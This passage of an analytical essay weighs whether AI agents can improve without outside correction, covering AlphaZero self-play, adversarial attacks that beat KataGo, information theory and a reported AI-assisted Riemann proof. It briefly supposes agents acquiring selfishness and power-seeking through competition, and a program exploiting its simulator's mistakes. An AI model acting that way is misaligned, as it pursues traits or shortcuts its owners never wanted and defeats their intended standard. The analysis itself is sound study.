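Miikkulainen's group had supplied the arm, the target and the method of search, but not the knowledge of how to reach the target without the main motor. So Deutsch is right that programmers contribute more than people often notice, but it doesn't follow that they contribute everything. His test would be informative if it succeeded, but a failure might only mean that selection needs a good starting point, as Lenat found when most small changes to his large blocks of code broke them.

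In a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch objects to the fixed standard itself. A chess engine searches for checkmate and can't decide that an interesting game would be better than a win. Deutsch thinks a truly general intelligence could, because it would invent, criticise and improve its goals as it does its other ideas. He says a stream of external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to such a mind.

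If he is right, improvement depends more on criticism than on rivals, so anyone who defends the fifth premise can't easily rely on him. But he doesn't explain how the agent would recognise a better goal. He denies that any criterion could guarantee this, and expects even the best ideas to contain mistakes. His position is consistent, but the agent would keep any errors that all its ways of criticising share.

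### A bridge, an astronomer and two bakeries

Competition here means feedback from rivals that are also adapting. Timing eight versions of a sorting routine and keeping the fastest is selection but not competition, because none of the versions changes in response to the others.

Suppose engineers park loaded lorries on a new bridge, expecting it to sag by 20 mm, and it sags by 35 mm. They learn that their calculations were wrong and by how much. No other bridge was involved, and the lorries don't get heavier as the engineers become more skilful.

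An astronomer working alone might predict that a comet will return on 3 March, then see it return on 9 March. The astronomer revises the theory, and the next prediction is wrong by only an hour. A better telescope later makes it possible to detect errors of a few seconds. The astronomer has no opponent, but observations can keep revealing errors in the theory for as long as the measurements become more precise.

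The third case is a town with two bakeries. One finds a way to sell a €3 loaf for €2.50 and takes customers from the other, which then copies the method and opens an hour earlier. Each improvement makes it harder for the other bakery to keep its customers. As Hayek observed, competition shows how to do things better and forces others to imitate the improvement. If the town had only one bakery, its sales would still show whether people would pay €3 for a loaf, but not that somebody else could sell it for €2.50.

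Rivals make the task harder as they become more skilled, without anyone having to write harder tests. They also make selection possible without a stated standard. Customers choose between the bakeries by taste, price, distance and habit, and nobody has to decide how much each should count. Similarly, nothing in natural selection required cheetahs to be fast, and a slower, stealthier cat might have caught just as many antelopes.

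The same features have drawbacks. Competition measures only relative success. If one chess program beats another 60% of the time this year and again next year, both may have improved or both may have become worse. With more than two rivals, there may be no consistent ranking, as with some of Eurisko's fleets.

Competition also rewards whatever wins, even if it is no better at the task. A sorting program could gain customers without sorting any better by saving their lists in a format that no rival program can read. *The Selfish Machine* raises the more serious worry that natural selection can produce selfishness and a hunger for power, because it is ruthlessly competitive and favours cooperation only under specific conditions. An agent that uses survival among rivals as its standard may therefore acquire traits that its owner never wanted.

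The fifth premise is therefore false as stated. Engineers and astronomers get corrections without rivals, and nothing suggests that these run out sooner than the corrections that competitors provide. The fourth premise still holds, that an agent needs outside correction for errors its own knowledge can't reveal. Rivals, which might be copies of the agent, are useful for correction when nobody can state the standard or write harder tests fast enough.

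Competitors can also share a mistake. If both software companies had used the same alphabet table, neither would have lost customers to the other over Ö.

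## Self-play in games

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, often earlier versions, so every improvement also makes its next opponent harder to beat. Where this works, the agent can have competition without outside competitors.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. The question was reasonable in 2011, although one program had already come close. Meep, which its developers described in 2009, started with random settings, trained by playing itself, and then won 13 of 15 games against human international masters. But it could evaluate positions using only features that people had chosen.

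DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules but no human games, no opening moves to memorise and no advice about what makes a position good (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a board position and assigns each possible move a probability, which is roughly a guess at how promising the move is. It also predicts the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are worthless.

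Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well in earlier simulations, or that the program has rarely tried. The more often the program searched a move, the more likely it is to play it. The same network plays both sides, and the rules determine who won when the game is over.

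The program then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the predicted one. For each move, *π* is the share of the search that went to it and *p* is the probability the network gave it. If the network gave a knight move a probability of 10%, but 480 of the 800 simulations tried it, training pushes the 10% towards 60%. If the network predicted 0.2 for a game that its side went on to win, the squared error is 0.64, and training pushes the prediction up.

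Searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network first predicts. The network learns to predict those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better predictions and can find even better moves. The final results of the games keep this training directed at winning, because a checkmate counts as a win whatever the network predicted.

For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. One of the game-playing chips would have needed about five years to play them all. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match once training was complete, it won 28 games and drew 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

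DeepMind trained separate versions of AlphaZero for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The shogi version beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and the Go version beat an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one general method could be strong at chess, shogi and Go.

### What DeepMind supplied

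A later commenter on Kruel's post wrote that a program had now taught itself chess, "depending on how you interpret" the phrase. AlphaZero's designers had still given it the legal moves, the definition of winning and a simulator that matched real chess exactly. During a search, the program used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, recognise the end of a game and score the result.

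The designers also made some smaller choices: they matched the network's structure to the board's grid, counted very long chess games as draws, and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves. They used Stockfish only to measure the result, not in training.

People set AlphaZero's standard, the simulator applied it, and self-play could not correct it. If a programmer had mistakenly scored stalemate as a win for the player who forces it, AlphaZero would probably have become very good at forcing stalemate, and another 44 million games would not have exposed the mistake.

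AlphaZero improved enormously in a closed system, receiving no outside information about chess after training began. Its feedback was external because the rules, rather than the network's own evaluations, determined the result of each game. A separate question is whether the games created new information or only revealed what the rules already implied.

### Beating the previous version

After each round of training, AlphaGo Zero's new version replaced the best earlier one only if it won at least 55% of the games between them. This test of improvement measured strength against only one opponent.

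In rock-paper-scissors, each version of a program can beat the one before it without any overall progress. Suppose version 1 plays rock about 80% of the time and otherwise picks paper or scissors at random. Version 2 favours paper to the same degree and scores about 75% against version 1, counting a draw as half a win. Version 3 favours scissors and scores about 75% against version 2. Version 4 favours rock, which makes it identical to version 1, and it scores about 75% against version 3.

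The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, would record steady progress if each version's rating came only from its games against the one before. In this system, a player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A score of 75% therefore corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. The last column below gives each version's average score against three fixed opponents, each favouring a different sign.

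| Version | Favourite | Score against previous version | Chained rating | Score against fixed field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | Paper | 75% | 191 | 50% |
| 3 | Scissors | 75% | 382 | 50% |
| 4 | Rock | 75% | 573 | 50% |
| 11 | Paper | 75% | 1,908 | 50% |

After ten updates, the newest version would score 75% against version 1, 50% against version 2 and 25% against version 3, even though the ratings imply that it would lose to the original only about once in 59,000 games.

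Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe the difference between the two kinds of game mathematically. In a transitive game, each agent *v* has a single strength *f*(*v*), and its advantage over another agent *w* is

*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*).

In a transitive game, an agent that beats its predecessor is also better against everyone else. In a cyclic game, every agent's advantages and disadvantages cancel out across all possible opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and both sides have the same options, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Cycles are common where players move at the same time or hide information, as in poker.

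In games where the transitive part is large, copies of a program make very good opponents because they improve along with it. A fixed opponent stops being a useful test once the program is much stronger. Against an opponent 800 Elo points weaker, a program scores 99.0%, and gaining another 35 points raises this only to 99.2%. Against an equal opponent, the same gain raises its score from 50% to 55%.

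KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains much as AlphaZero did, and volunteers have contributed more than 106 million games to its current training run. Its website warns that its ratings may be slightly inflated because its networks play only one another. The project rates each network against a variety of others, partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

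### Pools, leagues and outside tests

The simplest remedy is to keep old versions and test each new one against all of them. Version 4 of the rock-paper-scissors program would score 75% against version 3, 25% against version 2 and 50% against version 1. Its average would be 50%, so it would not count as an improvement. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes a system that does this, called Digital Red Queen. It uses a language model to evolve small programs that compete for control of a simulated computer's memory, and each new program competes against all the previous champions.

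A more elaborate method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), decides how much to train against each old version. It plays every agent in the pool against every other, then calculates a mixture of them that none of them can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this would be an equal mixture of the three types. PSRO then trains a new agent against the mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats. Versions of PSRO did much better than ordinary self-play when Balduzzi and colleagues tested them on games in which players divide limited resources among several contests.

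A pool can reveal a cycle only if it contains every strategy in that cycle. If it has some programs that favour rock and others that favour paper, but none that favours scissors, paper will look like the best choice. Leagues address this by training some agents specifically to find weaknesses. In AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, "exploiter" agents tried to beat the main agents, which then trained against the exploiters.

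These methods help, but they can still leave weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which agents trained with a league or PSRO were generally harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. But every finished agent eventually lost more than half of its games to a new opponent trained against it.

Not every game needs a pool. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game without one. It then spent two months at the top of the public one-on-one rankings and beat the strongest human players. The ranked games tested it against opponents that its own training had not produced.

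A few games allow an even stricter outside test, because a solver can calculate the best move in every position. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on two of them, including Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The Connect Four program chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but it made mistakes in all 60 of its test games against itself, usually starting at or near the opening move.

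The other game was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. On a 10 by 11 board, the program matched the solver on only 47.4% of the moves that Kong and colleagues could score. When they added the solver's choices to its training, it matched on all of them. In Connect Four, the same change raised the match rate only from 78.5% to 84.9%.

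The programs' results against themselves could not have revealed these mistakes, because any program, strong or weak, scores 50% against an exact copy when each plays both sides equally often.

Human opponents can also be a useful check. In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which gave him extra stones on the board to offset the program's advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought as many as six stones might be necessary. Three games is a small sample, and Shin said he could not be confident of winning consistently with that handicap. But the result suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human was smaller than those analysts believed.

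### Beating superhuman Go programs

The clearest evidence of what self-play can miss also comes from Go, where Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. There were reasons to expect this to fail. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Other researchers had argued that real games become more transitive as players improve, which would leave few cycles among superhuman programs.

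Wang and colleagues' adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own side of each game, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not inspect its weights. The untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so it first faced weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions that searched further ahead.

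The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

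The researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, and the new adversary found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but typically keeps estimating its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

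This "cyclic" attack, named for the ring, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play far better than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

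The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. This is another rock-paper-scissors cycle, at a level of play where researchers had expected such cycles to have largely disappeared.

People can carry out the attack too. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

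KataGo trained on millions of games, usually against a copy of itself with the same blind spot. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, so their games will contain few examples to learn from.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. Within months the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of its games against the repaired program.

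Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on more than twice as many of these special positions, but a new adversary still won 65% of games. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, which the researchers called the gift attack, where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

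In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. This made KataGo harder to beat, but not secure. By the end, it could defeat all the earlier adversaries when it searched ahead, but the final one still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

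Finally, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo had used. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small local patches and might therefore have trouble recognising a large ring, whereas a transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program reached the level of top human players, but an adversary won 78% of games against it with another cyclic attack. KataGo's own training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and this experiment suggests that the switch alone may not remove the flaw.

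Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. But KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which people can explain to a beginner. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. They think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually work, and suggest PSRO as another possibility.

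The arms race is also evidence that competition corrects only the mistakes a rival finds a way to exploit. KataGo faced an adversary that adapted in every round, but each adversary was developed from the previous one and found variations on the same attack.

### Which premises survive

AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it surpassed every program and person it might have learned from. For games like these, self-play disproves the premise that unlimited correction comes only from competition, if competition means outside rivals. Self-play also disproves the stronger version of the fourth premise, that new information must keep entering the system.

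The premise that knowledge cannot reveal its own errors still holds for errors that every copy shares. But the adversary that exposed KataGo's error started with random weights and no knowledge of Go beyond what the training set-up supplied. It learned by playing KataGo under the same rules, with a different aim. So the correction required something other than KataGo's own way of judging positions, but the same closed system could have produced it.

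The successes of self-play in games don't contradict the premise that improvement is relative to a standard, since the rules supplied the standard. They also come mainly from games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) expects self-play to become superhuman in such games with enough computing power. But it argues that progress can stop when one copy of a model sets tasks for another, as in some training of language models.

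### What could replace the rules

To use AlphaZero's method in science or business, an agent would need a substitute for the game's rules. The substitute would have to determine what follows from each action and who has won, correctly and millions of times, using few resources each time.

In science, nature determines the result of every experiment, but experiments are often slow. A laboratory running one experiment a day would need about 120,000 years to run as many experiments as AlphaZero played games of chess. A simulator is faster but contains only what its designers know, as in Lenat's example of a simulator built on Newton's laws.

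An agent that designs batteries would have the same difficulty if its simulator left out a chemical reaction that slowly ruins the electrodes. Its designs might score better every week and still all fail within a year of use. Making copies of the agent compete would not help, because they would all use the same faulty simulator. Somebody would have to build some of the batteries and see how long they lasted. Mathematics is an important exception, because a proof checker can apply its rules as reliably as a chess program applies the rules of chess.

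Self-play is harder still to use in business. Two copies of a program that manages a bakery could compete in a simulated town, but a programmer would have to decide how the customers behave. If simulated customers cared only about price, each version could win them from the last by using cheaper flour to lower its price, until the bread was so bad that no real customer would buy it. The owner would also have to decide what counts as winning, which might be this year's profit, keeping the shop open for another 20 years or making the best bread in town.

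The owner could make the simulated customers more realistic by comparing their purchases with real sales. The program could then do most of its practice in the simulator, but its designers would need to keep checking the simulator as customers' tastes changed and the program found new ways to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

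## What computation can discover without new data

AlphaZero received no information about chess once its training began, yet it went from random moves to superhuman play. This is consistent with a basic theorem of information theory, which says that processing data cannot add information to it, because the theorem's measure of information already includes anything an agent could work out from the data. Some critics overlook this when they conclude from the theorem that an agent cannot improve by working only on what it already has.

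### The data-processing inequality

Suppose the customers of a sorting program are either all German or all Swedish, with equal probability. The program's only evidence is one log entry, which points to the right country 90% of the time. By the formula used earlier for matches between two versions of a program, this entry conveys 0.53 bits about the country. The program could copy the entry a thousand times or write a long essay about it, but the result would convey at most 0.53 bits about the country.

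In general, let *X* be what the agent wants to know about, *D* its data, and *Z* whatever it produces from the data. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the average number of bits that *Z* reveals about *X*. The data-processing inequality states that if *Z* depends on *X* only through *D*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*).

The proof counts the information in *D* and *Z* together in two ways:

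*I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *D* | *Z*),

where the bar means "for someone who already has". Someone who already has *D* learns nothing more about *X* from *Z*, so the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) can't be larger than *I*(*X*; *D*). Random numbers don't help, because a dice roll reveals nothing about the customers.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to a model that trains on its own output. The model *Z*ₜ writes some training examples, and its successor *Z*ₜ₊₁ learns from them. If nothing else enters the process,

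*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ),

so a hundred rounds of training leave the model with no more information about its subject than it had at the start. The inequality only rules out a gain. But a finite set of examples leaves things out and training is imperfect, so in practice each round tends to lose something. Li and colleagues explain model collapse, the loss of variety or accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output, in this way.

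A judging model also went wrong when each round of its training used its own earlier judgements. It had to decide whether replies to users met certain criteria, which it had to infer for itself. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them.

An outside signal *S* raises the limit:

*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₜ).

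In the sorting example, a second log entry that is also right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the first entry's, would raise the total from 0.53 bits to 0.74.

Li and colleagues count proof checkers, test suites and fixed judging models as outside signals, as long as they don't change with the model. A chess simulator would also qualify, even inside a closed system. This is a sensible way to classify training methods, but it doesn't quite follow from the mathematics. An agent with the rules of chess in its memory already has everything that determines who won a game, so the simulator's result adds zero bits of information in the sense used by the inequality. AlphaZero's need for 44 million games must therefore be explained by something other than this kind of information.

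### Can a program write a smarter one?

DaemonicSigil answers a similar objection, based on Kolmogorov complexity, in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*. The objection is that a smarter program must be more complex, and that no program can write one more complex than itself.

One commenter uses a ball thrown on the Moon to show that a better predictor can be simpler. Suppose someone throws it straight up at 10 metres per second, so that it lands about 12.3 seconds later. One program stores 100 evenly spaced heights and draws straight lines between them, which makes it wrong by up to 3 mm. Another uses the formula

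height = 10*t* − 0.81*t*²,

which is shorter and doesn't make this error. The first program could have found the formula by fitting a curve to its own 100 heights, without anyone throwing the ball again.

The objection is partly right, because a small program that never receives data can only write programs of limited complexity. If a program *p* writes a program *q*, the complexity of *q* can exceed that of *p* by at most a constant, since a short extra program could run *p* and then run its output. Another commenter adds that a predictor able to learn every pattern up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex.

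This ceiling is unlikely to stop an actual agent soon. It would stop an agent that was already the best possible program of its complexity, but the first version people write is unlikely to be anywhere near that good. An agent can also go beyond the ceiling by reading data. For example, a simple interpreter can run a program of any complexity that somebody gives it.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which makes it a poor guide to practical ability. A few lines of code can list every possible program, including all the excellent ones, but the list would be useless without a way to tell which ones are excellent. Finding out could take longer than the age of the universe.

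### Logical and empirical ignorance

Both objections leave out the difference between logical and empirical ignorance. An agent is logically ignorant when it doesn't know what follows from the information it has, and it can fix this by computing. Empirical ignorance is not knowing facts that the agent's information doesn't settle, which it can learn only from new evidence.

An agent can find the factors of 8,051 without new data. If it tries the prime numbers in order, it will find that 8,051 = 83 × 97 on its 23rd attempt. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and the axioms of mathematics determine which theorems follow from them, though finding either can take an enormous amount of work. The rules of chess don't determine whether it will rain in Hamburg tomorrow, so an agent can't work that out from them.

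A question is a matter of logical ignorance if the agent could answer it given unlimited time to think. A sorting program could work out how many comparisons a new routine makes on any given list, but not what share of next year's lists will arrive nearly in order. The Gödel machine could not answer the second kind of question when its axioms contained no information about its future lists.

Many practical questions are limited by both computation and data. A weather service starts from measurements of today's atmosphere and calculates what should happen next. A faster computer can improve the forecast by using a finer grid, but once most of the remaining error comes from gaps in the measurements, the service needs more weather stations.

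What an agent can discover without new data also depends on what it has stored. An agent that has never seen any German can't work out that German customers expect to find Ö with O, but one with a German dictionary in its memory can discover this from the order of the words, even if it has never considered the question. A language model trained on a large part of the internet may therefore still be able to discover a great many things without new data.

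Some of those discoveries could be about the agent's own standard. A program could have done Gilbert's calculation if it had Finley's tornado figures and a reason to compare Finley with a forecaster who always says "no tornado".

Logical ignorance isn't always easier to overcome than a lack of data. A 600-digit product of two primes determines its factors just as 8,051 does, but finding them may take longer than anyone can wait. The person who chose the primes could end the search immediately by revealing one. Outside help can therefore be extremely valuable even when the agent already has all the information it needs in principle.

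### Measuring what computation adds

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information that accounts for the observer's limited computing power. It begins with a puzzle about AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the training method both have short descriptions, so by the usual measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. But its neural network holds megabytes of learned numbers that make it a superb player.

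Their measure, epiplexity, is roughly the amount of structure that an observer can learn from some data within a time limit *T*. The observer looks for the program *P* that can run within the limit and has the smallest value of

|*P*| + *E*[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and *P*(*X*) is the probability the program assigns to the data. The second term is the average number of extra bits needed to reconstruct the data exactly from the program. For the best program, |*P*| is the epiplexity, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer.

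Suppose a file contains a million bits, 90% of them zeros. A 100-bit program that gives each bit a 90% chance of being zero leaves about 469,000 bits to specify, for a total of 469,100. A 10,000-bit program that recognises subtler patterns leaves 400,000, for a total of 410,000. An observer who can run the longer program therefore finds 10,000 bits of structure in the file. If that program is too slow for an observer to run, they find only 100 bits of structure, and about 469,000 bits look random instead of 400,000.

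A simple process can also produce data that looks random. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits. Someone with unlimited time could try every key, so the string contains no more information, in the usual sense, than the key does. If the generator is secure, an observer with realistic limits on computing time can't distinguish the string from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, so the computation has produced apparent randomness but almost nothing to learn.

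An experiment by Finzi and colleagues with cellular automata shows that computation can also produce structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. For each of three rules, the researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied the rule 48 times, and trained language models on 100 million tokens (the units in which a model reads data) to predict the final row from the first.

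| Rule | Progress in training | Apparent randomness | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fast, then complete | Little | Little |
| 30 | None | Nearly all | Almost none |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Some | A lot |

Rule 15 changes each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. After 48 steps the colour changes cancel out, leaving the original pattern shifted 48 places to the right, so a model can learn the result quickly. Rule 30 mixes the cells so thoroughly that the models learned no usable pattern. Rule 54 produces complicated patterns that a model can partly predict, and the models kept learning more of these patterns as training continued.

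The first row determines the last under all three rules, so an observer with unlimited time would learn nothing new from the last row. The data-processing inequality therefore still holds. But Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure an observer with limited time can extract, and running the automaton can increase that amount.

The order of the data also affects what a model learns. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, they put the final position either after the moves or before them. The information was the same in both cases. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but a model given the position first has to infer how the game could have led there. With enough computing power, models learned more structure when the position came first, though their predictions were less accurate.

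Epiplexity counts structure whether or not anyone needs it, so it doesn't measure improvement. A program that became an expert on rule 54 might be no better at sorting customer records. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they guarantee is only logarithmic in the data's length. Their evidence for larger amounts comes from estimates based on trained networks.

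### Pretraining with no data

Language models are normally pretrained to predict huge amounts of text that people wrote. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced that text with the output of programs generated by another model. If computation can create structure worth learning, the model might get better at predicting real text without training on any.

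The system has two neural networks, a generator and a learner, which share the same design and both start from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language that can still express any computation. The system runs the programs, and the learner tries to predict their output one byte at a time. Some programs use random numbers, so their output can vary between runs.

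The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it when the learner found an output hard to predict, but a program could earn that reward by printing random bytes. They instead rewarded outputs that would push the learner further in directions it had already been moving. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward is

|*g* · Δ|,

where Δ describes how the learner's weights have changed since the halfway point of training so far, and *g* describes how the new output would change them.

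Suppose the learner has only two weights and Δ = (3, 0). An output with *g* = (2, 0) builds on recent progress and earns a reward of 6. Random bytes might give *g* = (0, 2), which earns nothing because it is perpendicular to Δ. An output the learner has already mastered gives *g* close to (0, 0), so it also earns almost nothing.

Cowsik and colleagues trained models of several sizes on up to 34.36 billion tokens of program output. They then tested the learners on real text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and mathematical sequences, with no further training. The prediction errors fell steadily as the amount of computation *C* grew, roughly following

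error = *E* + *AC*^(−*α*),

where *E* is a floor that more computation would not remove. The values of *α* were comparable to those from training directly on natural data. If *α* were 0.1, for example, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the gap between the error and its floor.

When Cowsik and colleagues instead drew programs at random from the same language, favouring short ones, the learner improved much more slowly. Training on artificial grammars worked well for text but less consistently for other kinds of data. The self-play learner also learned to infer a new task from a few examples, and the generator discovered some well-known mathematical sequences.

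A similar *α* means a similar rate of improvement, not equal performance. The learner could pick up general prediction skills, such as detecting that a sequence repeats or that one pattern contains another, but it couldn't learn that Paris is the capital of France. Even the general skills help only because real text and images contain the sort of patterns that short programs produce, as Lattimore and Hutter would expect. The system couldn't have checked that they do without outside data.

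The researchers let in a little outside information by testing models on web text and DNA to choose the learning rate and a few other settings, which they acknowledge as a limited leak. Picking the best of 1,000 settings would convey at most about 10 bits, far less than billions of tokens of text contain. But those bits came from performance on real data, which was the standard that mattered. The researchers used them because they had no obvious way to choose the settings from the artificial data.

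### Schaul's mathematician and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best place to look for large discoveries without new evidence, because the axioms already determine what follows from them. Schaul used mathematics for his imagined closed system, which has a proof checker and a starting collection of theorems and conjectures for the agent to prove. The agent can store smaller results of its own in a second collection, which starts empty. In his scenario, the agent learns to break hard problems into reusable pieces and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis.

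The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude.

The proof followed six months of rapid progress. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May. OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* adds that on 6 October one of its models proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis,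 a step toward the full hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that the quasi-Riemann proof combined many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, starting from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. His argument used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute.

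*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a note in which Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem, where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace the missing technique. Claude then suggested that, for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, or 1,000 when *X* is a million. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

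Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that one of the proof's central ideas is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. Similarly, in simple arithmetic, a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 must be zero. The proof connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians had studied long before language models existed.

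Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument took up only 6.6% of this code. The rest built the tools for it, including much established mathematics not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Schaul's agent would begin with no stored lemmas, whereas Claude could draw on theories that mathematicians had developed over decades.

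People had also supplied the exact statement to prove. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim in a file, but not that the claim correctly states the famous problem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they and others had already added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. If someone had written that statement carelessly, Claude might have proved something much easier, and Lean would have accepted it.

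### Who checked the checker

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why Lean can check a language model's proofs without circularity. The check depends on a small piece of code, the kernel, which applies fixed rules of logic and works nothing like a language model. Programmers have written separate versions of the kernel in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share a bug.

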